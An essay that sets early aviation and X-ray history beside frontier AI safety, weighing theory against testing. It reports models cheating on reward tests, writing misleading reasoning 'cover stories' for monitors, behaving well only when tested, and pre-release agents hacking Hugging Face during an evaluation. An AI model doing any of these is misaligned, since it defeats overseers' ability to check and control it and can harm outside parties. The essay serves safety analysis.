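This is a theory in the sense used for flight, with assumptions clear enough to show where it stops working. But frontier models are not the kind of machine it describes. Developers train these models and then find out what they do, with no reliable way to give them an aim or the right kind of uncertainty about it. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their supplement, "Nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI." Russell could accept this and conclude that companies should stop building AI that way.

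### What would count as understanding

Russell would accept a proof that a system of a certain design benefits people, given stated assumptions about the system and the people, but Yudkowsky would not expect one. In *Irretrievability* he says that mathematics can't prove an AI safe even in principle, and that space engineers don't ask for such guarantees because a probe encounters conditions their tests didn't cover. These engineers start with a design that ought to work for well-understood reasons, then spend years looking for anything that could make it fail, and he thinks AI developers don't have such a design.

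Yudkowsky's standard is closer to a predictive account of failures than to a proof. Janků, Reddel and colleagues call for something similar in *We have no science of safe AI*. They contrast today's practice of fixing known faults with a science that would let people anticipate new ones. They also recommend safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A company could argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy despite its abilities. Showing that a model is too weak requires much less theory than showing that it is trustworthy, so a company could use a weak model long before it understood a strong one.

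Amodei calls the present lack of understanding of how AI models work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" and hopes for the equivalent of an MRI scan that would fully reveal what goes on inside a model. Early fliers did not understand lift either, but they knew what every strut was for.

Yudkowsky and Soares set a very high standard for such a reading. In another supplement, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they cite Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its builders could fully explain what every number inside it meant and roughly predict the effect of changing one. No one can do this for a large language model.

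The supplement also describes what a partial reading can achieve. Language models used to answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, recorded which parts of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, became active when it answered. Some of those parts were usually active for dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity associated with dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky praised the demonstration but noted that a programmer could have fixed the same error with a five-line program and no research. The researchers had explained a mistake that people already knew about, and even a complete reading would not show developers how to build a model with the right goals.

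The difference between these standards is easier to see with a specific failure, such as a model tampering with the tests for its code. A proof could show that the model cannot change the test files. A predictive account would predict how often tampering would occur with models and tasks that nobody had tried. A reading might show, while the model worked, that it was looking for a way to fool the tests. The proof is the most certain but covers the least, because the model could still write code that passes the tests without doing the job.

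Nobody has stated what it means for an AI to be safe as exactly as mathematicians have stated the Riemann hypothesis, and this is now a bigger obstacle to proving an AI safe than checking the proof. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the hypothesis, found with an unreleased version of the company's model Claude. A computer checked every step, and mathematicians had known exactly what they wanted to prove since 1859.

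People may also claim an understanding they don't have. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque AI models. Researchers who study the insides of models rejected this, and a partner at the firm later admitted it was untrue. Anyone enforcing a rule that required understanding before use would have to be able to recognise such a claim as false.

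### Doubts inside the laboratories

The report by Mills, which the news site Axios published on 24 November 2026, is mainly about fears that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot safely release such models. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believe a safe release is possible. The same people said the strongest internal models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard or even impossible to contain or control in tests.

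They describe two technical problems. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, which may include bypassing safeguards. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If this is right, developers are losing the easiest way to check a model's reasoning at the time they most need it.

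Some of the employees think researchers can solve the problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Another debate is whether the companies should keep future frontier models internal and give outsiders access only through narrower products, for example in science or mathematics.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that its responsibility begins in training, that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

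Anonymous sources can't show how common these doubts are, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But neither reply disputes that the models are hard to control. Anthropic is also right about internal use, because the models behind the Hugging Face attack were unreleased, and a rule that applied only at public release would have come too late to prevent it. The green lights are better in this respect because developers would need them before switching the system on.

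The report is weaker evidence that employees want a theory, because someone who doubts a model is safe to release might be satisfied by a better sandbox or a long run of good test results.

### Delaying research and delaying use

The Wright brothers would have failed the green-lights test, because the theories of lift and stability were still unfinished in 1903. A rule that demanded a nearly complete theory would have prevented their flights, which is a good reason not to apply such a rule to ordinary research. Their example is much less relevant to putting a dangerous system to use, because they risked mainly their own lives.

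An essay by Roots of Progress, an organisation that studies technological progress, argues that the Wrights could not have solved control without building and testing an aeroplane. The history of stability theory supports the general point, since Bryan's equations were of little use until other people had made the measurements they required. Forbidding experiments until the theory is ready may therefore prevent the theory from being developed. This is a strong argument against delaying research but a weaker one against delaying use, because wind tunnels and test flights without passengers could supply the measurements Bryan wanted.

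With AI, though, experimenting on a sufficiently capable model may be as dangerous as using it. Janků and colleagues would therefore set the safety standard by a system's power, whatever its purpose. They argue that a drone built for family photographs but able to carry a heavy load needs the same scrutiny as a military one. Under this standard, researchers could keep studying weak models. They would have plenty to do, since the model that misjudged 9.11 was small and its error still took ingenuity to explain.

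Soares, who co-wrote the book, sees a drawback even in that research. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he writes that people have little chance of controlling smarter-than-human AI without a "science of artificial minds," but he expects such a science to make AI more powerful long before it makes AI safe. Lilienthal's tables could likewise help a designer build either a safer glider or a more ambitious one. If Soares is right, asking for theory first is not enough, because people would also have to refrain from using it to build the dangerous system early.

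A theory can also be about the wrong thing. Bryan and Williams used flat-plate formulas that could have made a dangerous curved wing look safe. Yudkowsky notes that the engineers at Chernobyl had a written theory of why their reactor would not explode. Russell's mathematics could similarly mislead a company that applied it to a language model that only talks as though it were uncertain about people's wishes. Some of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) said the field had relied too much on theoretical argument, yet many also wanted a fundamental science of AI. Those positions are compatible. The danger of a wrong theory is a reason to keep testing after developing a theory, but it doesn't justify releasing a dangerous system with no theory at all.

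The main harm of waiting is that it delays benefits, since patients gain nothing from a medicine that stays in the laboratory. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares would in effect outlaw promising progress. Suppose that more capable AI would save a million lives a year. A ten-year delay would then lead to ten million deaths that AI could have prevented, equal to about 0.12 per cent of the people now alive. If only the lives of people now alive count, the delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.12 percentage points. Someone who thought Yudkowsky and Soares were very probably wrong could still support the delay, but only with some reason to expect that people would understand or control AI better after ten years.

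## The view that careful testing can take the place of theory

People who have no theory of a machine can still test it before they rely on it, and they can arrange the tests so that most failures do little harm. On this view, AI companies need not wait for a science of AI, because good enough testing can take its place. The best precedent is the work of Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers in Dayton, Ohio, who went from a kite in 1899 to a powered aeroplane in 1903 without a theory of lift or stability.

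In his 1901 lecture, Wilbur Wright compared learning to fly with learning to ride a difficult horse. A rider can get on and learn by practice how to respond to each trick, or watch the horse from a fence and then go indoors to work out how to handle its jumps and kicks. Wilbur admitted that watching is safer but thought that practice produces more good riders. Anyone who wants perfect safety, he said, should "sit on a fence and watch the birds." The comparison makes the brothers sound more reckless than they were, since they did much of their work on the ground.

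### Kites and short glides, 1899 and 1900

Wilbur thought other people had done most of the work on wings and engines, so he began with control. He had noticed that buzzards twist the tips of their wings to balance in roll. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, he was idly twisting an empty inner-tube box in the shop in July 1899 when he saw how to copy the birds. The top and bottom of the box stayed parallel while its ends took different angles. A pair of wings, one above the other, could twist the same way. The side with the larger angle would gain lift, the other side would lose it, and the machine would roll. The brothers called this wing warping.

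Wilbur tested the idea that summer on a kite with a 5-foot span, so a failure would have lost him only some pine and cloth. He controlled the kite from the ground with four cords tied to two sticks, and the side with the larger angle rose every time.

He next wanted a glider that could carry a man. He thought Lilienthal's five hours in the air was far too little practice, so he planned to tether the glider in a steady wind, where a pilot could balance it for hours a few feet above the ground. Using weather records, he chose Kitty Hawk, a remote place on the North Carolina coast with strong winds and soft sand.

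The 1900 glider had two wings, each 17 feet by 5, with a total area of 165 square feet. The pilot lay flat on the lower wing to reduce drag. The glider had no tail. The pilot controlled pitch by tilting the forward elevator, a small horizontal surface in front of the wings.

Wilbur Wright (1900), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, reports that a pilot could hardly work the warping and the elevator at the same time, so the brothers tested them separately. When they finally glided down a sand hill, two helpers ran alongside and pressed down whichever wing tip rose, so the pilot had to control only pitch. The glides covered 300 to 400 feet, close to the slope. Some landings were at nearly 30 miles per hour, and nobody was even bruised. But the tethered practice had failed for lack of lift, and Wilbur got about two minutes of gliding instead of the hours of practice he had hoped for.

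### A third of the expected lift

Engineers at the time calculated lift with an older version of the lift equation:

$$L = k\,S\,V^2\,C$$

Here L is in pounds, S is the wing area in square feet and V is the wind speed in miles per hour. The number k, called Smeaton's coefficient after an eighteenth-century British engineer, is the force on one square foot of flat plate held square to a wind of one mile per hour. The accepted value was 0.005. C compares the wing's lift with the force on such a plate of the same area, and Lilienthal's table gave 0.545 for an angle of 3 degrees. For the 1900 glider in a wind of 21 miles per hour, this gives

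$$0.005 \times 165 \times 21^2 \times 0.545 \approx 198 \text{ pounds}$$

The glider weighed 190 pounds with a man on board, so it should have stayed up. In practice it needed a wind of about 25 miles per hour and an angle of nearly 20 degrees. In that wind, the same calculation gives 281 pounds of lift at 3 degrees, about 50 percent more than the glider needed. Culick thinks the true angle was probably somewhat less than 20 degrees but still close to a stall. If the brothers had practised for hours on the tether as planned, they would have been flying close to a stall, the condition that killed Lilienthal.

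Wilbur suspected that the wings were too flat, that the cloth leaked air, or that Lilienthal's table was wrong. For 1901 the brothers gave the wings a deeper curve, like the one in the table, and nearly doubled their area to 308 square feet. The equation now gave 243 pounds of lift at 3 degrees in a 17-mile-an-hour wind, just enough for the glider and pilot, who together weighed 240 pounds. In trials, the wind did not hold up even the empty glider at that angle, though it weighed only about 100 pounds. The lift was barely a third of the calculated amount. The brothers then compared two small surfaces, one of them airproofed, and found no difference, so leaking cloth was not the cause.

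By September Wilbur had four explanations. He thought the wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, Smeaton's coefficient was at least 20 per cent too large, and Lilienthal's 0.545 was nearly 50 per cent too large. He also thought that two wings, one above the other, lifted a little less than two separate ones. Correcting the calculation for the gauge, the coefficient and the table gives

$$\frac{243}{1.15^2 \times 1.2 \times 1.5} \approx 102 \text{ pounds}$$

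which leaves only a modest shortfall for the interference between the wings to explain. The numbers fit well, but they were not all correct. The brothers later decided that Lilienthal's measurements were very good and that Smeaton's coefficient was much further out than Wilbur had supposed.

### Two stalls in one day

Wilbur's trouble with pitch in 1901 was more dangerous than the shortfall in lift. On the first day, 27 July, the glider kept diving into the sand, and he had to lie nearly a foot further back than planned before it would fly 300 feet. Even then he needed the elevator's full power. Twice the nose rose until the glider stopped in the air. The first time, a shout from the ground warned him. He turned the elevator as far as it would go and moved his body forward, and the glider settled flat onto the sand.

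Culick infers that a false belief led Wilbur into these stalls. Wilbur expected the centre of pressure to move backward as the angle of attack increased, as it does on a flat plate but not on a curved wing below the stall. So when a gust raised the nose, he prepared for a dive and used the elevator to raise the nose further.

Two visitors to the camp, Edward Huffaker and George Spratt, had suggested while the glider was being built that the centre of pressure might behave this way. The brothers thought they had guarded against it until they removed the upper wing and flew it alone as a kite. In a light wind the wing flew at a large angle and pulled upward on its cord. In a strong wind it flew at a small angle and pulled downward, so the centre of pressure must have moved behind the centre of gravity. They flattened the wing's curve with extra wires, and Wilbur was soon gliding up to 389 feet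 and flying in winds of up to 27 miles per hour.

The brothers had settled that question with a kite, but their kite tests had also misled them about turning. In free flight, the wing with the larger angle sometimes dropped, and the glider turned the opposite way from what they expected. The Wrights explain in *The Early History of the Airplane* that the larger angle also produced more drag, which slowed that wing until it lost more lift than it had gained. The kite's ropes had probably hidden this effect by keeping the wing from falling back. Wilbur left Kitty Hawk so discouraged that he predicted nobody would fly in the brothers' lifetimes.

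### The wind tunnel

Back in Dayton, the brothers looked for a cheap way to check the figures. They mounted a bicycle wheel horizontally above the handlebars of another bicycle, with a curved plate and a flat one on its rim, and rode hard up and down the street to make a wind. If the published values had been right, the wheel would have stayed still, but it turned.

They then built wind tunnels. The larger one, finished in October 1901, was a wooden box six feet long and 16 inches square inside, with a fan at one end and a window on top. They used bicycle spokes and hacksaw blades to make the balances that measured the forces. Wright and Wright say that they measured nearly 50 surfaces at every two and a half degrees from 0 to 45, while the National Park Service counts 38 surfaces. With 19 angles per surface, that is between 700 and 950 combinations. Testing that many full-size gliders would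 have taken a lifetime and might well have killed them.

The brothers doubted their instruments when the force on a square plate seemed greater at 30 degrees than at 45, contrary to every earlier measurement. To check, they made a weathervane with two plates set at 80 degrees to each other, so that each plate met the air at 40 degrees when the vane pointed straight into the wind. If the result was right, a slight turn to 39 and 41 degrees would put more force on the plate at 39, and the vane would keep turning until the plates stood at about 30 and 50 degrees. The vane turned as expected. The brothers could not explain the effect, but they had used their measurements to predict the vane's behaviour correctly before they built it.

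They also replaced Smeaton's coefficient of 0.005 with 0.0033. This raises the calculated wind needed to lift the 1900 glider at 3 degrees from 21 to about 25 miles per hour. That is close to the wind the glider actually needed, but the correction doesn't explain why it also needed an angle of nearly 20 degrees. The rest of the shortfall in lift probably came from the wings' shallow curve, their short, broad shape and the interference between them.

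With their wind tunnel, the Wright brothers could improve their wings without knowing why one shape was better than another. Their 1901 wings were 22 feet by 7, and their 1902 wings were 32 feet by 5. Prandtl's theory, which explains why a long, narrow wing has less drag for the same lift, came sixteen years later.

### The movable rudder

According to *Wagging Its Tail*, the 1902 glider's lift came very close to what the brothers had predicted from their wind-tunnel tests. They had added two fixed vertical fins at the back to stop the glider from turning the wrong way. The fins helped in most turns but caused a new kind of accident, which the brothers called "well-digging." If the glider slid sideways towards a low wing, air struck the side of the fins and swung the nose further towards that wing. The low wing slowed down, lost lift and hit the sand, and the glider spun round it.

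Orville worked out the cause one night when too much coffee kept him awake. He proposed a rudder that the pilot could turn to cancel the swing. Wilbur didn't want to give the pilot another control, so he suggested connecting the rudder to the wing-warping wires. With this change the pilot could control pitch, roll and yaw. The brothers made nearly 1,000 glides that autumn, some longer than 600 feet and some in winds of 36 miles per hour. While they were learning, they fixed either the elevator or the warping in place so they could practise one at a time.

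A thousand glides without a death is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Lilienthal died after about 2,000 glides. If the Wrights had run the same risk per glide, they would still have had a 61 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. Better evidence that they were safer is that they flew low, over sand, with controls much stronger than weight shift.

### Four flights in 1903

Even the Wright brothers, the best example of testing without theory, needed theory to design the propellers for their powered machine. They had expected to adapt the theory of ships' propellers, but marine engineers had only formulas from experience, which the brothers could not convert to air. Orville Wright says in *How We Made The First Flight* that they had neither the time nor the money to find a good propeller by trial, so they relied more on theory than marine engineers did. They treated each blade as a wing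 moving along a spiral, and after a couple of months of argument they could calculate its thrust from their wind-tunnel tables. Their first propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier builders had managed. Robert Ash, an engineer at Old Dominion University who tested replicas, says in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wind Tunnel Results Will Help Flyer Recreate History* (2003) that the flight would have been impossible without these designs.

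The Wright brothers kept testing when tests were easy to run. Chanute told them that the chains driving the propellers would probably waste 20 per cent of the power. They had allowed for only 5 per cent, and the difference would have used up their whole margin. They hung a chain over a toothed wheel with bags of sand on both ends, measured how much extra weight it took to move it, and found a loss of 5 per cent.

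On 14 December 1903 Wilbur let the nose rise too far, and the Flyer stalled and came down after three and a half seconds. Three days later the brothers made four flights, into a wind that averaged 27 miles per hour during the first and 24 by the last.

| Flight | Pilot | Distance over the ground | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orville | 120 feet | 12 seconds |
| 2 | Wilbur | About 195 feet | Under 13 seconds |
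| 3 | Orville | Just over 200 feet | 15 seconds |
| 4 | Wilbur | 852 feet | 59 seconds |

The Flyer's four flights together lasted less than 100 seconds. On the first, it kept rising suddenly to about ten feet and then darting towards the ground, and a downward dart ended the longest flight. Ten years later Orville wrote, "I look with amazement upon our audacity." He said he would no longer make a first flight in such a wind, even on a machine that someone else had already shown to be safe. He explained that the brothers had gone ahead in 1903 because they were confident in their tables and their three years of gliding.

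### How much they learned without risking a flight

Jason Crawford recommends the Wright brothers as a model in *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, published by The Roots of Progress, which he founded. They solved control before adding an engine, so that if the engine failed they would descend slowly rather than fall. They flew the glider as a kite, stayed low and chose soft ground. Inventors who put power first, such as Samuel Langley, failed. Crawford quotes Wilbur's warning that "carelessness and overconfidence are usually more dangerous than deliberately accepted risks." He also notes that the brothers could see what might kill them, whereas early X-ray workers did not know that the rays were damaging their hands. He does not claim that the Wrights' pattern transfers directly to AI, and he leaves it to experts in each field to decide how much caution is right.

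According to one reply, Crawford is right that the Wright brothers had to build and test an aeroplane to solve control, but the point is misleading. Testing an uncontrollable aeroplane was so dangerous that the brothers had to get most of their information from birds, kites, a wind tunnel and separate trials of each part. By the time they risked a powered flight, they had little left to find out. If that is right, AI developers should be asking what safer tests could teach them most of what they need to know before deployment.

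The reply is mostly right about powered flight, but it overstates how much the work on the ground revealed. The Wright brothers discovered the stalls, the wrong-way turns and the "well-digging" only by gliding with a man on board. Their kite tests had not revealed the turns, and their wind tunnel did not measure them. Manned glides were therefore essential, and they were safe enough only because a failure meant a short drop onto sand.

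The brothers also didn't get the long practice that Wilbur had thought so important. Culick puts their gliding between 1900 and 1903 at less than six hours for the two of them together, hardly more than Lilienthal's five. They had plenty of accidents too, though both survived. Only about 100 of the 115 to 120 powered take-offs they had completed by October 1905 ended in a successful landing.

### The equation they never wrote

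The Wright brothers measured lift and drag with great care but, like the other pioneers, never wrote the equation for turning forces. Culick traces the worst fault of their aeroplanes to this omission.

The Wrights put the elevator in front mainly because Lilienthal had died in a glider with a tail, and because the pilot could see it there. They could not calculate how this would affect stability. An aircraft is unstable in pitch if its centre of gravity is behind its neutral point. A horizontal surface behind the wings moves the neutral point back, and one in front moves it forward. The Flyer's neutral point was near the front edge of the wings. Its wings, engine and pilot made up most of its weight, and its centre of gravity was about 30 per cent of the way from the front edge to the rear, so it was unstable. The brothers would have had to add about 300 pounds of ballast, nearly 40 per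 cent of the Flyer's weight, just to bring the centre of gravity up to the front edge.

Engineers have since measured the effect. NASA's *Wright Flyer* describes a two-week test of a full-size replica in March 1999, in a wind tunnel at NASA's Ames Research Center, at speeds of up to 30 miles per hour. Calculations based on data from such replicas and smaller models show that an error in pitch doubles in about 0.6 seconds if the pilot does nothing, so an error of 1 degree grows to about 10 degrees in two seconds. The Flyer was also unstable in roll and yaw, where errors doubled in about two seconds. Air Force test pilots who flew a simulation found that they could lose control of roll while attending to pitch, and they thought the aircraft nearly unflyable with the rudder fixed.

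In the simulations, a skilled pilot can control the Flyer by moving the elevator about 4 degrees for every degree of error, though the aircraft keeps swinging up and down. Orville saw much the same motion in 1903 and blamed it on the irregular wind, his inexperience and an elevator that tended to overshoot. All three may have contributed, but none would have led him to the underlying fault.

In 1904 the Wright brothers tried to cure the swings by moving the engine backward, which made the instability worse. They saw the mistake after one flight and confirmed it with a second, and afterwards they carried up to 70 pounds of ballast at the front. Testing corrected the error quickly, but they could not learn from it how much ballast a stable machine needed or that a tail at the back would have been easier. They added a tail in 1910 and removed the front surface within a year or so.

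The brothers had even built a steadier machine without recognising it. The wires that flattened the wings of the 1901 glider also bent the rear edges slightly upward, which made the glider much easier to balance. Wind tunnel tests of a replica show that it could fly stably over a useful range of speeds. The brothers credited the easier balance to the flatter curve. When they chose the wing for the Flyer, they looked for the most lift for the least drag, and they had no equation from which to learn that the wing's pull on the nose was also worth measuring. The shape they picked pulled the nose down strongly.

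People disagree about whether the Wright brothers wanted an unstable aeroplane. In 1908, Wright and Wright wrote that they had decided on a machine that "would not tend to right itself," because the devices that steady an aircraft in calm air disturb it in gusts. Ash likewise says that they "deliberately exploited instabilities," as a cyclist does. Culick finds no evidence that they designed the Flyer to be unstable. These accounts can be reconciled, because the brothers wanted gusts to affect the machine as little as possible. That calls for a neutral machine, whereas an unstable one magnifies every disturbance. They seem to have chosen to do without stability and then, with no way to calculate it, gone much further than they intended. Culick, in *Meet Fred Culick*, calls the original Flyer "difficult and dangerous to fly," and he wanted the wind tunnel data so that he could make a flying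 copy safer with small changes.

### Testing frontier models

AI's closest equivalent to the wind tunnel is pre-deployment evaluation, much of which companies do themselves. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk, which concerns help with novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

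The Wrights' low glides resemble staged or restricted release, in which a company limits who can use a model, or for what, until it knows more. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. Companies can also restrict a model's results. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they are withholding the methods.

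Both companies have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic (2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have access much like that of employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place in banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI (2026), in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators in November. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

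The visitors at Kitty Hawk show that embedding evaluators is useful but that access is not enough. Huffaker and Spratt were right about the centre of pressure before the 1901 glider flew, but the Wrights listened only after two stalls. Likewise, when an embedded evaluator finds a problem, someone with the power to delay the release has to act on it. Under these arrangements the evaluators can publish what they find, which puts pressure on the company but doesn't stop it from releasing the model.

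Tests are harder to rely on when a system is used at large scale. If evaluators run 1,000 trials and see no failures, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. That might be good enough for a glider with two pilots. But a model used a million times a day could still fail 3,000 times a day at that rate, even if all those uses resembled the trials. A staged release helps catch rare failures if each stage is large enough to reveal them and the company waits for the results before starting the next.

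The Flyer's instability points to a different weakness, which is that testing can miss what nobody thought to measure. The brothers measured very accurately what they knew to be important, but they left out the turning forces. Evaluators can measure how often a model tampers with tests or helps with weapons because they have already thought of those failures. More trials of the same kind will make the figures more precise but won't identify the failures they have overlooked.

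### Whether anyone can test a model without running it

The small metal wings in the Wright brothers' wind tunnel could not carry anybody, so no result could hurt the brothers. A test of an AI model usually has to run the model itself. The objection is that AI therefore has no equivalent of the wind tunnel, and that testing a dangerous model is itself dangerous.

For most models this objection is too strong. The harm a model can do depends on what it can reach, how long it runs and who acts on its answers, and testers can limit all of these. They can give it a ten-minute task on a computer with no internet connection, or require a person to approve each action. They can also try a method on a small model first. These tests are more like the glides with helpers at the wing tips than the tunnel, because they use the real machine but limit the harm a failure can do.

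The objection becomes much stronger when a model may be able to escape its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack. Testers then need to know roughly how capable a new model is before they run it, because they have to build the containment first. They can partly solve this problem by pausing training to test the unfinished model, so that each version is only a little stronger than the last one tested. This works only if the abilities that matter for escape also grow in small steps.

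The Wrights met a simple version of this problem in 1901. They flew the glider on ropes from a steep hillside in a 35-mile-per-hour wind, and it pulled upward and forward so well that they tried it with a man on board. The pull threatened to drag the men holding the ropes off their feet, and the brothers stopped the experiment after four or five minutes.

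## The view that early flight is the wrong comparison for AI

Critics of the comparison with flight say that AI gives many people no chance to notice the danger and get away from it. The men who held the glider's ropes at Kitty Hawk could feel it pulling and let go. An AI model can harm people who never agreed to the risk, sometimes without their noticing. It may behave well only while someone is testing it, and its worst failure could leave nobody to learn from it.

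### Who takes the risk

The Roots of Progress describes the catastrophic risk for the Wright brothers as dying in a crash. People who risk only their own lives can reasonably object when strangers want to judge whether their machine is safe enough. Most early fliers risked only themselves. Lilienthal, Pilcher, Maloney, Lefebvre, Ferber and Fernández were flying the machines that killed them, and only Selfridge died as a passenger.

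There were exceptions from early on, though. Cayley stayed on the ground while a boy and then a man rode in his gliders, and Maloney was flying a glider that John Montgomery had designed. Within eight years of the first powered flight, aeroplanes had also become a danger to people who had nothing to gain from them. In May 1911 an aeroplane hit a group of officials at the start of a race from Paris to Madrid and killed the French war minister, Maurice Berteaux. That November an Italian pilot dropped bombs in Libya.

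So the difference is one of scale as well as timing. Wray (2026) points out in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* that more than a billion people use AI, and that its effects reach others who never helped develop it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes a case in China in which fraudsters used AI-generated videos of the actor Jin Dong to convince fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him. Some sent money, and one nearly divorced her husband. Unlike the fraudsters, the victims hadn't chosen to use AI and didn't know they were dealing with it.

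AI has so many users that even a very low rate of harm would affect many people. If it seriously harmed one user in a million each year, that would be about 1,000 people. By de Pagniat's figures, flying killed about 250 people in the five years from 1908 to 1912.

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is strong evidence that developers can put others at risk even with a model they haven't released, whereas the Wrights risked only themselves. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the incident to pre-release models whose hacking abilities it was evaluating. Alspach's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (2026) identifies two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI called "even more capable." They broke into Hugging Face's systems without a person directing them. Clément Delangue, who runs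 Hugging Face, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, but he called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

A company that withholds a release can therefore still put others at risk. An aircraft maker can protect bystanders by testing over an empty desert, but an AI developer has to rely on containment, which failed in this case.

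### Whether the danger shows

When fliers fall, they and everyone watching know it at once, so X-rays are a better comparison for dangers that stay hidden. People started using X-rays almost as soon as Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895. Fourteen days after the announcement, Otto Walkhoff lay on the floor for 25 minutes with a photographic plate in his mouth to take the first dental X-ray, according to *Early victims of X-rays* (Sansare, Khanna and Karjodkar, 2011). In *Radiation*, a history of the warnings about X-rays and radium, Lambert writes that people assumed that what they could not sense could not hurt them.

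The harm from a large dose of X-rays did show quickly. In July 1896 William Levy had his head X-rayed from eight in the morning until ten at night so that surgeons could find an old bullet. His whole head blistered within a day. The harm from smaller doses took years to appear. Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues (2015), in *Early X-ray workers*, collected data on 198 people who died of skin cancer caused by the rays. On average, chronic skin inflammation appeared about 8 years after they started the work, cancer or the loss of a finger came after about 20 years, and death after about 30.

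The quick injuries made the slow ones harder to recognise. Several operators who had never had a serious burn believed they were immune. Some had long since reduced their exposure by the time their skin broke down, and stopping altogether did little good. According to Lambert, even the exposure limits that experts proposed in the 1920s were meant to prevent only the immediate effects.

Even long studies can miss harm this slow. *Potential biomarkers of chronic low-dose radiation exposure for nuclear medicine technologists* describes a study that followed US army X-ray technologists from 1946 to 1974 and found no increase in cancer. The study ended before most of the men reached the ages when cancer is most common. Researchers who followed British radiologists until 1997 did find extra cancer deaths among those who had started work before 1921.

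William Rollins, a Boston dentist, had a good measured rule for X-ray shielding by the early 1900s, so the deaths of X-ray workers can't be blamed on the lack of a theory. He put a photographic plate outside the X-ray tube and considered the shielding adequate if the plate did not fog within seven minutes. Between 1900 and 1904 he published more than 200 papers urging doctors to use the smallest possible exposure, but many ignored him. The German Radiological Society published the first rules of protection in 1913.

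Some AI failures are as obvious as a crash. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X after an update relaxed its safety filters. Screenshots spread within hours, and Grok's developer, xAI, removed the posts and temporarily suspended the chatbot's text replies.

Harm from companion chatbots, which people use for friendship and emotional support, is more like harm from a small dose of X-rays. Stanford HAI describes a study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of the companion app Replika. The researchers found cases of verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm and other damage. They also found that some users went along with harmful behaviour because they had come to trust or rely on the chatbot. Such users may not complain for a long time, if ever.

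When a model confirms a false belief, the error is also hard to catch, because the people it misleads are the least likely to notice it. In one test, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 98.2 per cent on questions about true beliefs but only 64.4 per cent when the user stated a false belief as their own. Newer models may well do better.

Flight had some hidden dangers too, since a cracked propeller can look sound until it splits. But engineers know where to look for a crack, and no one yet knows how to check for similar hidden harm in someone who has talked to a chatbot every night for five years.

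### Whether the machine can act differently during a test

The air's force on a wing depends on the wing's shape, its angle and the flow around it, not on whether anyone is measuring. Tests of wings can still mislead. The ropes on the Wrights' kite hid the wrong-way turns, but the fault was plain once the brothers glided without ropes.

An AI model's output depends on its whole input, which may include signs that the task is a test, and some models recognise tests. The equivalent in aviation would be a fleet of aeroplanes that flew perfectly in every trial and crashed only when carrying passengers. More trials of the same kind would not reveal the fault.

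A model doesn't need anything like a human motive to behave well only when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only then. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model could learn to do something similar in training without its developers' knowledge, if it was rewarded for good behaviour only when someone was checking.

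Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks and never in a task it recognises as a test, and that it fails to recognise 2 per cent of the tests. The evaluators will then measure a failure rate of

$$0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001$$

or 0.1 per cent, a fiftieth of the true rate. In 1,000 trials they would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failure at all.

O'Connor, a former flight-test engineer, thinks AI developers can learn a lot from his old profession. But in *The Right Stuff for AI*, he accepts that a model may give different outputs for the same input, for reasons nobody can see. If a model also keeps learning after its release, its safe limits may change after testers have measured them.

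Sceptics say that people have been predicting for years that machines would turn against us, and that AI has mostly behaved like an ordinary technology. They are right that nobody has seen an AI pursue power without limit, as some theorists expected. But a model can behave differently when it is being watched without seeking power, and people familiar with tests inside the leading companies have described models that write misleading reasoning for their monitors.

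### Whether people can survive a failure and try again

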